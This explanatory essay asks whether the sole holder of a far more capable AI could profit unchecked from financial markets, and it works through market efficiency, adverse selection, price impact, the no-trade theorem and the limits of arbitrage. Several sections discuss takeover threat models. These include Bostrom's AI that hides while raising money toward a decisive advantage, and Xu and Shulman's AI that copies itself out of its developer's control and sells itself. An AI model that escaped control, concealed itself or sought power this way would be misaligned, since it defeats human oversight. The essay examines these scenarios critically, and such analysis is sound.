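# Could the sole holder of a far more capable AI exploit financial markets, and what would wide access change?

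## What the question asks and how traders make money

Traders make money when they forecast what an asset is worth better than the people they trade with. An AI system might forecast better than all of them, and some people who worry about concentrated power ask what would happen if only one actor had it. For example, a firm might privately build an AI whose price forecasts beat those of every bank and hedge fund, tell nobody, and then buy whatever the AI rates as underpriced and sell whatever it rates as overpriced. If every fund had a copy of the same AI, a fund that spotted a cheap share would usually find that its rivals had spotted it too, and that the share was no longer cheap.

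Two claims need testing. The first is that a *sole holder*, an actor that alone has an AI decisively more capable than anyone else's, could take money from markets unchecked. The second is that *wide access*, where many competing traders can use AI of about the same capability, would remove the gain. People often state these claims together, but the second could be true even if the first is false, because wide access might well remove a gain that was modest to begin with.

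A Stanford study gives a rough, small-scale picture of the firm's position. Ed deHaan and his colleagues trained a model on market data from 1980 to 1990, then had it use only public information to adjust the portfolios of about 3,300 American mutual funds once a quarter from 1990 to 2020 (Walsh 2025, *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*). The funds' human managers had earned $2.8 million a quarter beyond their benchmarks, and the model's adjustments added $17.1 million to that. But this was a simulation on historical prices, so the model's purchases never moved a price, and no rival had the same tool. Suzie Noh, one of the researchers, expects that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the model.

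### Who trades, and who pays whom

A share is a claim on part of a company's future earnings. Its price is what the latest buyer and seller agreed on. Its fundamental value is what those future earnings are worth today, which nobody can observe directly.

Many people trade without any view on whether a share is cheap. Harris (2015), in *Trading and Electronic Markets*, mentions savers who move money from one year to another, risk managers who pass a risk to somebody else, and gamblers who like the excitement. Economists call people who trade for reasons unrelated to an asset's value *noise traders*. An *informed trader* knows more about the value than the price reflects, perhaps from better analysis or earlier news. The informed trader hopes to earn an *edge*, also called alpha, which is the expected return beyond what the risk taken would earn, before trading costs. A fund that earns more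 over the years only because it buys riskier shares has no edge, since anybody willing to bear the same risk could have done as well.

These people trade through a *market maker*, a firm that offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, say $99.95 and $100.05. It earns the ten-cent difference when it buys a share from one customer and sells it to another. But if a customer knows that the share is really worth $105 and buys it at $100.05, the market maker loses almost five dollars. Economists call this loss to a better-informed trader *adverse selection*. The market maker usually cannot tell which customers are informed, so it widens the gap between its prices for everyone, and noise traders end up paying for informed traders' gains.

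An informed trader's own orders also reduce its profit. Suppose the firm's AI correctly values a share at $105 while the share trades at $100, and every 10,000 shares the firm buys push the price up by a dollar. After the firm buys 50,000 shares, the price reaches $105. Those shares cost $102.50 on average, so the profit is $125,000, half of what it would be if the firm could buy them all at $100. *Price impact* is the movement of the price against a trader that results from the trader's own orders. A market has high *liquidity* if people can trade a lot in it without moving the price far, and a strategy's *capacity* is the amount of money it can employ before price impact eliminates its advantage. A good forecast therefore doesn't guarantee a large profit. In the simulated market of *Limited profit in predictable stock markets*, even an ideal trader with perfect knowledge of the system could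 make only limited profits.

When a trader beats the market's return, the extra money comes from other investors. Imagine a market with two companies, A and B, whose shares each cost $100, and two investors, the AI firm and a pension saver, who each own ten shares of both. The firm's AI forecasts that A will rise to $120 and B will stay at $100, so the firm swaps five of its B shares for five of the saver's A shares, an even trade at today's prices. If the forecast is right, the whole market rises from $4,000 to $4,400, a return of 10%. The firm then has $2,300, a return of 15%, and the saver has $2,100, a return of 5%. Both have made money, but the firm has earned $100 more than it would have at the market's return, and that $100 came from the saver. If each had also paid a broker $5 for the swap, their combined return would have been lower than the market's.

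Dimensional's *Why Active Investing Is a Negative Sum Game* applies the same accounting to all American shares. Investors who hold every share in proportion to its market value earn the market's return before costs, so anything one skilled investor earns above that return must come from other investors who depart from those proportions. Pedersen (2018) points out in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* that this rule doesn't hold exactly, because companies issue and buy back shares and indexes change their membership. Even an investor who wants only to hold the market therefore has to trade regularly, and active managers as a group can earn something from those trades.

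The sole holder of a far more capable AI can therefore profit from trading only if other traders lose. Harris concludes that well-informed traders cannot profit from trading with one another, and that traders who regularly underperform do so simply because they trade. Choosing the wrong share every time would take as much skill as choosing the right one. Uninformed traders can avoid further losses by no longer trading.

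### Efficient for whom?

The standard reason to doubt that anyone can beat the market for long is the *efficient market hypothesis*. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if prices always "fully reflect" available information. He admitted that this was too vague to test. To sharpen it, fix a set of information, Φ, and let z be the return on a share beyond the normal return that investors expect for its risk. The market is efficient with respect to Φ if

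$$E(z \mid \Phi) = 0,$$

that is, if nobody who trades on Φ alone can expect anything extra. Three choices of Φ give the three forms of the hypothesis. In the weak form, Φ contains only past prices, so studying charts does not pay. The semi-strong form takes in everything that is obviously public, such as earnings announcements. The strong form adds private information, and under it not even a company's own officers could expect to profit from what they know.

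Fama thought the evidence available in 1970 supported the weak and semi-strong forms, but he did not expect the strong form to be literally true. Specialists on the New York Stock Exchange could see other people's unfilled orders and apparently made money from that information. Fund managers did not seem to have a comparable advantage. Fama reviews Michael Jensen's study of 115 mutual funds between 1955 and 1964, in which 89 left their investors worse off, after costs, than an equally risky mix of the whole market and a riskless asset.

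Competition between traders makes prices efficient, to the extent that they are efficient. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, efficient markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that if a signal shows a share is worth more than its price, competing traders buy the share and bid its price up until it fully reflects the signal. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, conclude that stable patterns disappear once many investors discover them. A sole holder has no rivals for its best signals. Only its own orders push the price towards the value it has computed, so it has every reason to place them slowly and in small pieces.

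Fama's definition allows for this case. He wrote that disagreement among investors about what news means does not make a market inefficient unless some of them can "consistently make better evaluations" of it than prices already contain. He also noted that a fund could outperform through "keener insight" into public facts or through monopolistic access to private ones, and that no one could tell which from its performance figures. The firm with the private AI would have keener insight, since it might learn more from the same company filings that everyone else reads. Barucca and Morone (2025), in *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency*, object that the three forms of market efficiency sort information into public and private but leave open what happens when traders differ in how much they can extract from the same information. CFA Institute's *The Algorithmic Market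 Hypothesis* (2026) raises a similar point about machines, since two AI models with different designs can draw different conclusions from the same public information.

A better definition of market efficiency takes the trader's abilities into account. Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, call a market efficient with respect to given resources, such as time or memory, if no strategy that uses only those resources can make a profit. In the simplest version of one of their examples, a share moves up or down by one dollar a day. Coin tosses decide the first two moves. On the third day the share rises if those moves went the same way and falls if they went opposite ways, and then the cycle repeats with fresh tosses. A trader who remembers only the previous day's move can't predict the next one better than chance, and so earns nothing on average. A trader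 who remembers the last two moves can predict every third move and profit from it, while breaking even on average on the rest. Both see the same public price history, but the market is efficient only with respect to the shorter memory.

Hasanhodzic and colleagues also construct a market in which a trader with a short memory trades first, and its orders create new patterns that let a trader with a longer memory earn more than it could have before. They designed the market to produce this result, and the traders take turns instead of competing at once, so the example proves only that this can happen.

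A market is efficient with respect to some information if revealing that information to everybody would not move the price. Franzoni (2026), in lecture slides, traces this test to the economist Burton Malkiel, and Evidence Investor gives the fuller wording used here. Suppose the firm published all of its AI's forecasts tonight. If prices jumped in the morning, they had not been efficient with respect to what the AI could work out, even if no human could have beaten them.

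How far they would jump depends on why prices look so random. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) contrasts two explanations and accepts some of each. Perhaps traders have already found the patterns and traded them away, in which case a much better forecaster would pick up what they missed. Or perhaps markets, like turbulent fluids, are too complicated to predict, in which case some of the randomness may defeat any forecaster. *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (2010) makes a related argument, that finding the best trading strategy becomes exponentially harder as the strategy takes more of the past into account, a difficulty an AI would face too. (Whether P = NP is an open question in computer science. It would mean that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check.)

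Hindsight can also exaggerate how predictable returns were at the time. Martin and Nagel, in *Market efficiency in the age of big data*, model investors who must learn which of many variables matter for companies' payouts. A researcher looking back will very probably find that returns in this model were predictable, even though the investors learned rationally from the data they had. The Stanford model avoids the crudest form of this problem because it trained on data from before the period it traded in, but its designers still chose its methods decades after that period.

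### What "more capable" and "unchecked" can mean

Better forecasting is only one way an AI could be the more capable trader. Harris distinguishes two opportunities for such a trader, which arise when uninformed orders push a price away from an unchanged value or when news changes the value but not the price.

Traders who act on news also need speed. Electronic traders often react within a few milliseconds, and Harris notes that they only need to be faster than their competitors. An AI that thinks for an hour could produce the best estimate of what an earnings report means and still trade after a much cruder program has taken the easiest profits.

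An AI might also be better at predicting what other traders will do. Barucca and Morone describe a 1997 *Financial Times* contest in which each player picked a number between 0 and 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to two thirds of the average. If all players reason perfectly, and expect the same of one another, they all pick 0. The average was 18.9 and the winning number was 13. Players who worked out the theoretical answer and picked 0 lost because they overestimated how well the others would reason. A trader can similarly profit from knowing what mistakes other people will make, or from guessing which orders they are about to send.

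Traders can also make money by moving or misleading the market. A large enough buyer can drive a price up on purpose. A trader can spread a false rumour, or mislead others about demand by placing orders it intends to cancel, a practice called spoofing that American law prohibits. Because manipulators profit by making prices wrong rather than by correcting them as forecasters do, an argument that competition among good forecasters makes prices accurate does not automatically apply to manipulation.

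"Unchecked" is equally ambiguous. It could mean that no competitor has an AI good enough to eliminate the firm's gains by trading, that the market sets no limit, so the firm could invest ten times the money and make ten times the profit, or that no regulator, court or government could stop the firm, tax it or freeze its accounts. A sole holder has no equal competitor by definition, but that doesn't remove the limits set by markets and governments. Its orders still move prices, the people it trades with can still refuse to trade, and its profits are still held by banks and brokers that have to obey the law.

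There are three competing positions on this question. The first is that a sole holder could make enough money from trading to help it gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The second is that price impact, thin liquidity and wary counterparties would limit even a far better trader, whether or not anyone else had the same AI. The third, which favours wide access, is that competing traders with equally good AI would trade on what it can work out until prices reflected it, as economists' models of informed trading describe, leaving little gain for any of them.

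## The case that the only holder of the best AI could take outsized profits

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argued on social media that a superhuman AI would make money fastest in financial markets, "almost by definition". He wrote that the first laboratory to build one "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could", because trading would earn more than charging other companies to use it. gentic.news (2026), a site that produces its articles with AI, reported the post in *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret*.

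Alston Ghafourifar, the chief executive of the AI company Entefy, had earlier described a similar scenario in VentureBeat. He imagined one investor combining many programs, each nearly perfect at predicting one thing, such as interest rates or inflation, into a system that could predict the price of any traded asset. He called this a "stock market singularity" and admitted that the technology of the time was nowhere near it. He also quoted the investment author Ben Carlson, who found it hard to imagine that other funds wouldn't copy the strategy until it stopped making money. Carlson's objection holds only if other funds can copy it, so anyone who argues that a sole holder could take outsized profits has to explain why they couldn't.

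Neither Mollick nor Ghafourifar spells out every step. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Market prices contain errors that a better mind could find.
2. Trading on those errors takes few staff, no factories and no customers.
3. The profits compound, because the holder can trade with them again at once.
4. The holder can keep its AI hidden.
5. Rivals cannot build an equally good AI before the gain has become decisive.

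If all five are true, the holder can turn a modest sum into a fortune large enough to matter to governments. The slower the profits compound, the longer the holder has to avoid detection and keep its lead in AI.

### Errors that a better mind could find

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has long argued that markets are efficient only relative to the people who try to beat them. He and Nate Soares define the idea in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alice is "epistemically efficient" relative to Bob in some subject if Bob can't predict any of the ways in which she is mistaken. Most investors are in Bob's position with the price of a heavily traded share. The price may be wrong, but they can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

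Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen makes moves that almost no human can improve on, but the chess program Stockfish can find his mistakes. Similarly, a far better AI might find mistakes in share prices that almost no human can. Hasanhodzic and colleagues define market efficiency in a way that makes this idea precise enough to prove theorems about.

But Mollick's "almost by definition" is too strong, because the AI has to beat the price, and a price combines what a great many people know. Yudkowsky and Soares stress how powerful that combination is. An AI could outperform every individual bank analyst and still be unable to improve on the price they produce together. The chess comparison also somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, since both players can see the whole board, whereas a company's earnings next year depend on events that haven't happened yet.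 Yudkowsky and Soares concede a related point, that even aliens with millennia more science couldn't count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly. Relative efficiency allows for errors in prices but doesn't establish how big they are.

There is some evidence that such errors exist. The Stanford model that adjusted mutual funds' portfolios found them in public information, at least when tested on historical prices. Yudkowsky and Soares mention friends who made money by predicting, before other traders did, how the COVID lockdowns would affect share prices. A reviewer noted in 2024 discussion slides for the Jacobs Levy Center, a finance research centre at Wharton, that trading with language models was most profitable in companies that few analysts cover or few institutions own. The reviewer also warned that price impact, fees and margin requirements (the collateral that brokers demand) would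 take much of the profit. Those were 2024 models, and a much better AI might find errors in companies that hundreds of analysts follow. But if the easiest errors to find are in neglected companies, a large fund would have the most trouble investing its money there.

A trader also has to be able to act on an error. To profit from an overpriced share, a trader borrows it, sells it, and buys it back after the price has fallen. Nobody can do this with a house. An AI that correctly forecasts a fall in house prices in one town can avoid a loss by not buying there, but that earns no profit.

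### What the holder needs to get started

A trader needs money, data, computers and a brokerage account, while the inventor of a better battery has to build a plant, hire workers and persuade carmakers to buy. When Ghafourifar wrote, about 1,360 hedge funds, with $197 billion between them, already relied on computer models to trade. Such automation is also risky. Ghafourifar recalls a trading program that went wrong in August 2012 and lost $10 million a minute. The firm took most of an hour to stop it and lost $440 million. A holder with $10 million and nobody monitoring the program would have lost everything in the first minute, though a far more capable AI would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

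In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom gives another reason to think an AI could run a large business with few people. He observes that companies become less efficient as they grow because their employees have their own aims, which the parts of an AI system need not have. He lists economic productivity among the "superpowers" of a superintelligent AI, since it could earn money and buy influence, services and computers. In his AI takeover scenario, the AI hides for a period while it raises money through legal or illegal business and buys computing power and data.

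People who fear a trading monopoly often cite Bostrom's book, which supports them less than they might expect. Trading is only one of many ways his AI could raise money. He mentions "subtly manipulating financial markets" as a possible route to power, but adds that it might be needlessly slow for a machine that could build advanced technology itself. In his account, money buys the things that give an AI its decisive strategic advantage, but he doesn't claim that a large enough fortune would amount to one.

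The holder might not need as much starting money as its rivals have in order to compete with them. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) consider an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. The employee has one ten-thousandth of the fund's money. But much of the fund's value lies in its trading strategies, so an employee who remembers them may leave with closer to a tenth of that value.

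Xu and Shulman then apply this to Alice, an AI that cost its developer $1 trillion to train and has copied itself out of the developer's control, so it can offer itself to a competitor. They assume that a monopoly on Alice's abilities is worth one to three times the training cost, that a second seller halves total profits, and that the competitor wins 10% to 50% of the market. With the lowest of these numbers, Alice is worth $1 trillion × ½ × 10%, or $50 billion, to the competitor. Xu and Shulman put the top of the range at $1.5 trillion, although their highest numbers multiply to $750 billion. Ben Pace, commenting on the post, doubted that profits would only halve, because two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to the cost of production. Xu replied that he had looked for data on this and found none.

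Their estimate is for an AI that sells its abilities rather than trading on them. Once the hedge-fund employee sells the strategies to another fund, both funds compete for the same mispriced shares. A sole holder therefore can't sell its abilities and still keep the full trading profit.

### How long a trillion dollars takes

Suppose the holder starts with $W_0$ dollars and earns a fraction $g$ on its whole fund every month. After $t$ months it has $W_0(1+g)^t$, so the time it needs to reach a target $W$ is

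$$t = \frac{\ln(W/W_0)}{\ln(1+g)}.$$

Going from $10 million to $1 trillion means multiplying the money by 100,000. A fund that doubles every month ($g = 1$) gets there in about 17 months. A fund that earns 10% a month still more than triples every year, but it needs about ten years. A large AI company that could start with $10 billion would need about seven months at the faster rate and four years at the slower one.

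Small changes in the assumed rate make an enormous difference. Xu and Shulman write that their hedge-fund employee, growing twice as fast as the old employer, would draw level in 13 years. That is correct if the employee's money doubles every year relative to the fund's. A commenter who writes as Hoagy read "twice as fast" as 10% a year against 5%, and got 189 years. (Dividing one growth factor by the other gives 198.)

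The formula also makes the strong assumption that $g$ stays the same as the fund grows. The doubling fund has to earn $10 million in its first month and about $655 billion in its seventeenth. In the earlier example of a share worth $105 but trading at $100, price impact limited the profit to $125,000, on purchases of about $5 million. A fund a thousand times as rich would still make only $125,000 from that error. To double its money, the holder needs eighty errors of that size in the first month and more than five million in the seventeenth. Errors in the shares of giant companies would yield more, since those shares can absorb larger orders, but giant companies also attract the most analysts.

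Now suppose that the holder could never take more than $1 billion a month out of all markets together, however much money it had. The fund would double every month for seven months, reach $1.28 billion, and then grow by $1 billion a month. It would take 84 years to reach a trillion dollars. With a limit of $10 billion a month, it would take about nine years. Either limit would prevent the rapid growth that compounding would otherwise produce. But both limits are invented, and we would need evidence about markets to know how much a superior trader could really take.

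This is the weakest of the five premises. Even if the other four hold, so that the holder keeps its secret perfectly and no rival ever appears, its profits stop growing once it has more money than it can spend on mispriced assets. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there is "not infinite stock market money to be had from one piece of knowledge", because trading on the knowledge corrects the price.

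The holder could try to keep its rate of return high by spending its profits on improving the AI. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, asked in *Superintelligence 7* (2014) why anyone should expect intelligence to explode when invested money merely grows steadily. One reader, SilentCal, answered that using intelligence to improve one's own mind is an entirely new kind of investment. Bostrom estimates that in the short run twice the funding buys twice the computers, which can run twice as many copies of the AI. More copies could study more companies, find more errors and earn more money for computers. This would slow the decline in the rate of return, possibly for a long time. Profits would still be limited, because once the AI knows what a share is worth, a better estimate earns nothing more. The simulated market in which even a perfectly informed trader made only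 limited profits is an extreme case of this.

The holder of the best AI could also grow its fund by taking money from outside investors. Hoagy notes that BlackRock, the asset manager, came to manage trillions of dollars mainly because clients gave it their money, and a fund can grow much faster this way than through returns alone. But the money would still belong to the clients, and it would be hard to raise without telling them why the fund deserves it.

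### Staying hidden

The holder has several reasons to keep its AI secret. Bostrom notes that just showing an invention is possible encourages others to develop it. He also thinks that governments would try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to superintelligence, and that a leading project is especially exposed to taxation and being broken up as a monopoly. Secrecy also helps in trading, because people who know they are facing a far better forecaster can refuse to trade or insist on prices that are worse for the forecaster.

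The sole holder of such an AI might be able to keep it secret. Bostrom recounts that cryptographers working for the British government knew two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography, a way of exchanging coded messages without first sharing a secret key, in the early 1970s, before academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978. He adds that a secret AI project could pose as an ordinary software company, and that an AI has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe. That last advantage applies only to an AI acting by itself, because a laboratory that owned the AI would still employ engineers who knew what it was doing.

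The British cryptographers could also keep their discovery secret and unused, whereas a trader has to act on what it knows. Someone else sees every order the holder sends. A market maker that keeps losing money to the same account can see that prices tend to rise after the account buys and fall after it sells, even if it doesn't know why. The holder can disguise its trading by spreading orders over many brokers, sending them slowly, and adding pointless trades, but these measures reduce its profit.

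Spreading the orders doesn't hide other investors' losses. If the holder takes $10 million in the first month, nobody will notice the losses among the ordinary ups and downs of thousands of funds. But if the holder's fund doubles every month, it takes about $5 billion in the tenth. By then some previously profitable firms would be losing money, and they would have a strong reason to find out who was trading against them.

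The sole holder of a far more capable AI could probably conceal the AI for longer than it could conceal the profits. gentic.news suggests that the first sign of such an AI could be a fund, or a company's trading division, that kept outperforming, and that its owners could deny the real reason for a considerable time. As Fama noted, you can't tell from performance figures alone where a fund's success comes from. But rivals who saw only the profits would still start looking for the cause, and some could spend billions on AI of their own.

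### Whether rivals catch up in time

Bostrom measures how long the Soviet Union or the United States led the other in six military and space technologies of the twentieth century. The leads ranged from one month, for putting a person in space, to 60 months, for missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. The table shows what $10 million would grow to over leads of various lengths if the rate of return stayed constant.

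| Lead | Example | Fund doubles monthly | Fund earns 10% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | First satellite | $160 million | $15 million |
| 6 months | Bostrom's imagined AI project | $640 million | $18 million |
| 36 months | Hydrogen bomb | More than all the world's wealth | $309 million |
| 60 months | Missiles with several warheads | More than all the world's wealth | $3 billion |

At 10% a month, even five years as the only holder would turn $10 million into only about $3 billion, the capital of a successful hedge fund. Monthly doubling would have to stop before it reached the impossible entries.

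Bostrom argues that even a short lead could be decisive, though his argument concerns AI progress and has little to do with trading. Suppose an AI takes nine months to go from human level to the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than all outsiders do, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then finishes in month 12, while its nearest rival reaches the point of rapid self-improvement only in month 15. Bostrom thinks the leader could use the resulting huge gap in ability to disable its competitors. He also argues that followers who fall too far behind may not understand the leader's methods well enough to copy them. If AI develops this way, the holder would have its decisive advantage within months, and trading profits would at most have helped to pay for computers along the way.

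Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubts that one group could get so far ahead. In a contribution to Grace's reading group, he wrote that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the lead is overwhelming. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everybody else. A reader, diegocaleiro, thought this requirement too high, partly because a project that could steal wealth faster than the world creates it wouldn't need to produce anything. Trading profits, like theft, come at other people's expense, but people who are losing money can stop trading.

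Xu and Shulman quote Christiano's argument that if somebody can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody else to spend half as much six months earlier on an AI that could only transform the economy, and to collect six months of enormous profits. Investors who expect this will keep funding the next slightly better model, so no developer gets far ahead of the others. Xu and Shulman infer that training a powerful model might return three times its cost, but not thirty. A developer could therefore hold the best AI alone for years only if it made a jump in ability that investors had failed to foresee. Christiano called such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

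## The case that markets would limit even a far better trader

Even if one developer made such a jump and no rival came close for years, it would still need other people to sell to it too cheaply or pay it too much, and it would have to stay solvent until prices moved as it had predicted. Economists have long studied both problems because well-informed human traders face them too.

### Other traders can refuse to trade

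*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) considers a grain trader who receives a private report on the state of the crop halfway through the growing season, and proves that under certain conditions there is no point in trying to speculate on it. If people trade only because of what they know, anyone who receives an offer to trade should take it as a warning and wonder what the other side has seen.

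They illustrate this with a bet between two people, here called Ann and Ben. A hidden number from 1 to 5 affects Ann's chance of winning a dollar from Ben.

| Hidden number | How likely it is | Ann's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

Ann can tell only whether the number is 1 or 2; 3 or 4; or 5. Ben can tell only whether it is 1; 2 or 3; or 4 or 5. Suppose it is 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, and Ben knows that it is 2 or 3. Each works out that they have a two-in-three chance of winning. If they think no further, they both take the bet.

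But Ben would refuse if the number were 1, because Ann would probably win. So if Ann knew it was 1 or 2 and Ben accepted, she could infer that it was 2. She would then refuse, because she usually loses at 2. Similarly, Ann would refuse at 5, so Ben would refuse whenever he knew it was 4 or 5. They both accept only at 3, where the bet is a coin toss that anybody who even slightly dislikes risk would turn down.

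The *no-trade theorem* generalises this result. It assumes that traders dislike risk and have already made every exchange that benefits them for other reasons, such as insurance. It also assumes that they agree on how to interpret evidence, even if they start with different opinions, and that everyone finds the proposed trade acceptable, knows that the others do, knows that the others know this, and so on. Under these assumptions, private information gives nobody a reason to trade. Any attempt to profit from it just moves the price, so Milgrom and Stokey conclude that a trader with new information is never "small".

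Some of these assumptions fit a far more capable AI badly. It has an advantage because it interprets the same evidence better than other traders, who may not know it exists. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theorem assumes every trader can calculate the right price, which leaves no need for a theory of how prices form. If they all could, the AI would have no advantage.

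The theorem also excludes noise traders. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models a market that has them. Customers come to a market maker one at a time, and each may buy or sell one share. Some are informed, perhaps only because they process public information better, as the AI would, and the rest are noise traders. The market maker can't tell the two groups apart, and competition keeps its average profit at zero.

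Suppose that a share is worth either $90 or $110, with equal odds, and that a fraction $q$ of orders come from someone who knows which. The rest are random. An informed trader buys only when the share is worth $110, which happens half the time, and a random trader also buys half the time. The market maker therefore breaks even at the selling price $A$ that satisfies

$$q\,(110 - A) = (1 - q)(A - 100).$$

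The left side is the market maker's loss to informed buyers, and the right side is its gain from random buyers. Solving for $A$ gives $A = 100 + 10q$. By the same reasoning, the market maker buys at $100 - 10q$.

| Orders from informed traders | Market maker sells at | Market maker buys at | Informed trader's gain per share | Random trader's average loss per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $101 | $99 | $9 | $1 |
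| 50% | $105 | $95 | $5 | $5 |

These are only the opening prices. Each purchase is evidence that the share is worth $110, so the market maker raises its prices. With 10% informed orders, its estimate of the share's value reaches about $107.60 once purchases outnumber sales by ten. With 50%, the estimate reaches about $109.30 once they outnumber sales by only three. An informed trader who sends a large fraction of the orders earns less on each one and runs out of profitable orders sooner.

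But a market maker can only protect itself against informed traders it expects. Suppose the firm's AI secretly sends half of all orders, but the market maker thinks only a tenth are informed and still quotes $99 and $101. It loses $9 on half of the orders and gains $1 on the rest, an average loss of $4 an order. It would soon notice, but the firm would already have made money.

The firm could also divide a large purchase into many small ones to reveal less of what it knows. Easley and O'Hara (1987), in *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets*, find that the size of a trade affects the price because it changes what people believe about the asset's value. But splitting the purchase only delays the price change. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, every order is already for a single share and comes from an anonymous customer, and the price still approaches the true value as orders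 accumulate.

The firm's other defence is that many people have to trade anyway. Glosten and Milgrom show that the market never closes if uninformed customers trade the same amount whatever the price, but that it may close if they can hold back. In one of their examples, a share is worth $1 or $11, and uninformed customers buy less as the price rises. Suppose the chance of $11 is one in five and 30% of customers are informed. Then the market maker loses money at any selling price low enough for uninformed customers to buy, so it stops selling. It can still break even when buying shares, so customers can still sell to it. If uninformed sellers also hold back enough, both sides of the market may close. The market then stays closed until the informed traders leave or their information comes out some other way.

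People who need cash would still trade with a far better trader if they had no cheaper way to get it, so it is too strong to say that nobody would. But in this model, informed traders make all their profit from those people, and they make less if those people can wait.

### A correct trader can run out of money

An investor can be certain that a price is wrong and still lose everything by betting against it. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains how. *Arbitrage* is buying something where it is cheap while selling the same thing where it is expensive, which in textbooks takes no money and carries no risk. In the paper's example, identical contracts to deliver German bonds cost 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys one in London, sells one in Frankfurt, and puts down deposits totaling 6,500 marks. The two prices have to meet by the delivery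 date, so a trader who holds both contracts until then is sure to make 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there immediately demands another 5,000 marks. A trader who doesn't have the money must close the position at a loss.

This demand for more collateral is known as a *margin call*. Professional traders who manage other people's money face a further problem, because their clients see the losses but can't judge the strategy. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a fund that starts with $F_1$ and invests $D$ of it at price $p_1$ has

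$$F_2 = F_1 - aD\left(1 - \frac{p_2}{p_1}\right)$$

after the price moves to $p_2$, where $a$ measures how strongly clients react to its results. If $a = 1$, the fund just bears its own loss. If $a$ is greater than 1, clients also withdraw money after a loss.

Suppose a share is certain to reach $100 eventually but now costs $80, and a fund has put all of its $100 million into these shares. The price then falls to $64. With $a = 2$, the fund loses $20 million on its shares and its clients withdraw another $20 million. Anyone who buys at $64 will earn 56%, compared with 25% at $80, but the fund has 40% less money and has to sell shares to pay its clients. Shleifer and Vishny point out that the clients are acting rationally, since they can't tell whether the fund was unlucky or incompetent.

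Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included two Nobel laureates in economics, nearly collapsed in 1998. It had about $4.8 billion of its own capital at the start of that year, according to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*. Some hedge funds made huge losses when Russia's economy collapsed in August, and the Federal Reserve felt it had to organise a rescue of Long-Term Capital Management. At a U.S. House hearing in 1999, committee chairman James Leach said it had taken the New York Fed and a consortium of 14 banks to keep the fund solvent.

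The episode shows why borrowing is dangerous even for skilled traders. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) explains that when prices swing violently, a fund that has borrowed heavily may have very little time to find the collateral its lenders demand. The most indebted large funds in September 1998 held assets worth more than thirty times their capital. At thirty times, a 3.3% fall in the value of the assets eliminates the capital. Congress's auditors, in *Long-Term Capital Management*, blamed banks and brokers for letting the fund become too large and too indebted. To borrow on this scale, a sole holder would need lenders to make the same mistake.

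A fund that had bet on AI got into similar trouble in July 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded Situational Awareness in 2024 to invest in companies that supply AI developers with chips, memory and electricity. It reported a 439% return for the first half of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. But it had borrowed heavily, and when AI shares fell, its banks made margin calls. Within days its assets were down to around $10 billion, from a peak of $45 billion earlier that month, Son (2026) reported for CNBC in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*.

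Ken Griffin's firm Citadel bought most of the fund's $16 billion of listed shares at a 10% discount, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026). Soon afterwards CoreWeave, one of the fund's main holdings, rose 47% in five trading days. In November, *Hedge fund of the year* (2026) said Citadel had unwound the positions at a profit. Citadel was in no hurry to sell, which The Daily Upside suggests helped prices recover, so the rebound doesn't prove that Aschenbrenner's forecasts were right. But Situational Awareness would have been better off if it could have waited another week.

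A far better AI would presumably have borrowed less. How much to bet is a separate problem from what to bet on, and an AI could be better at both. Suppose a drug company's share will be worth $150 if a regulator approves its drug and $50 if not. Other traders think approval is a toss-up, so the share costs $100. The AI correctly puts the chance at 60%. Now suppose it finds ten such bets in succession and wins six of them, as it should expect to. A fund that invests all its money each time multiplies it by $1.5^6 \times 0.5^4 \approx 0.71$, and so loses 29% without borrowing anything. A fund that invests 40% each time multiplies its money by $1.2^6 \times 0.8^4 \approx 1.22$, and gains 22% from the same forecasts. (The Kelly criterion, a standard formula for sizing bets, gives 40% as the best share for long-run growth here.)

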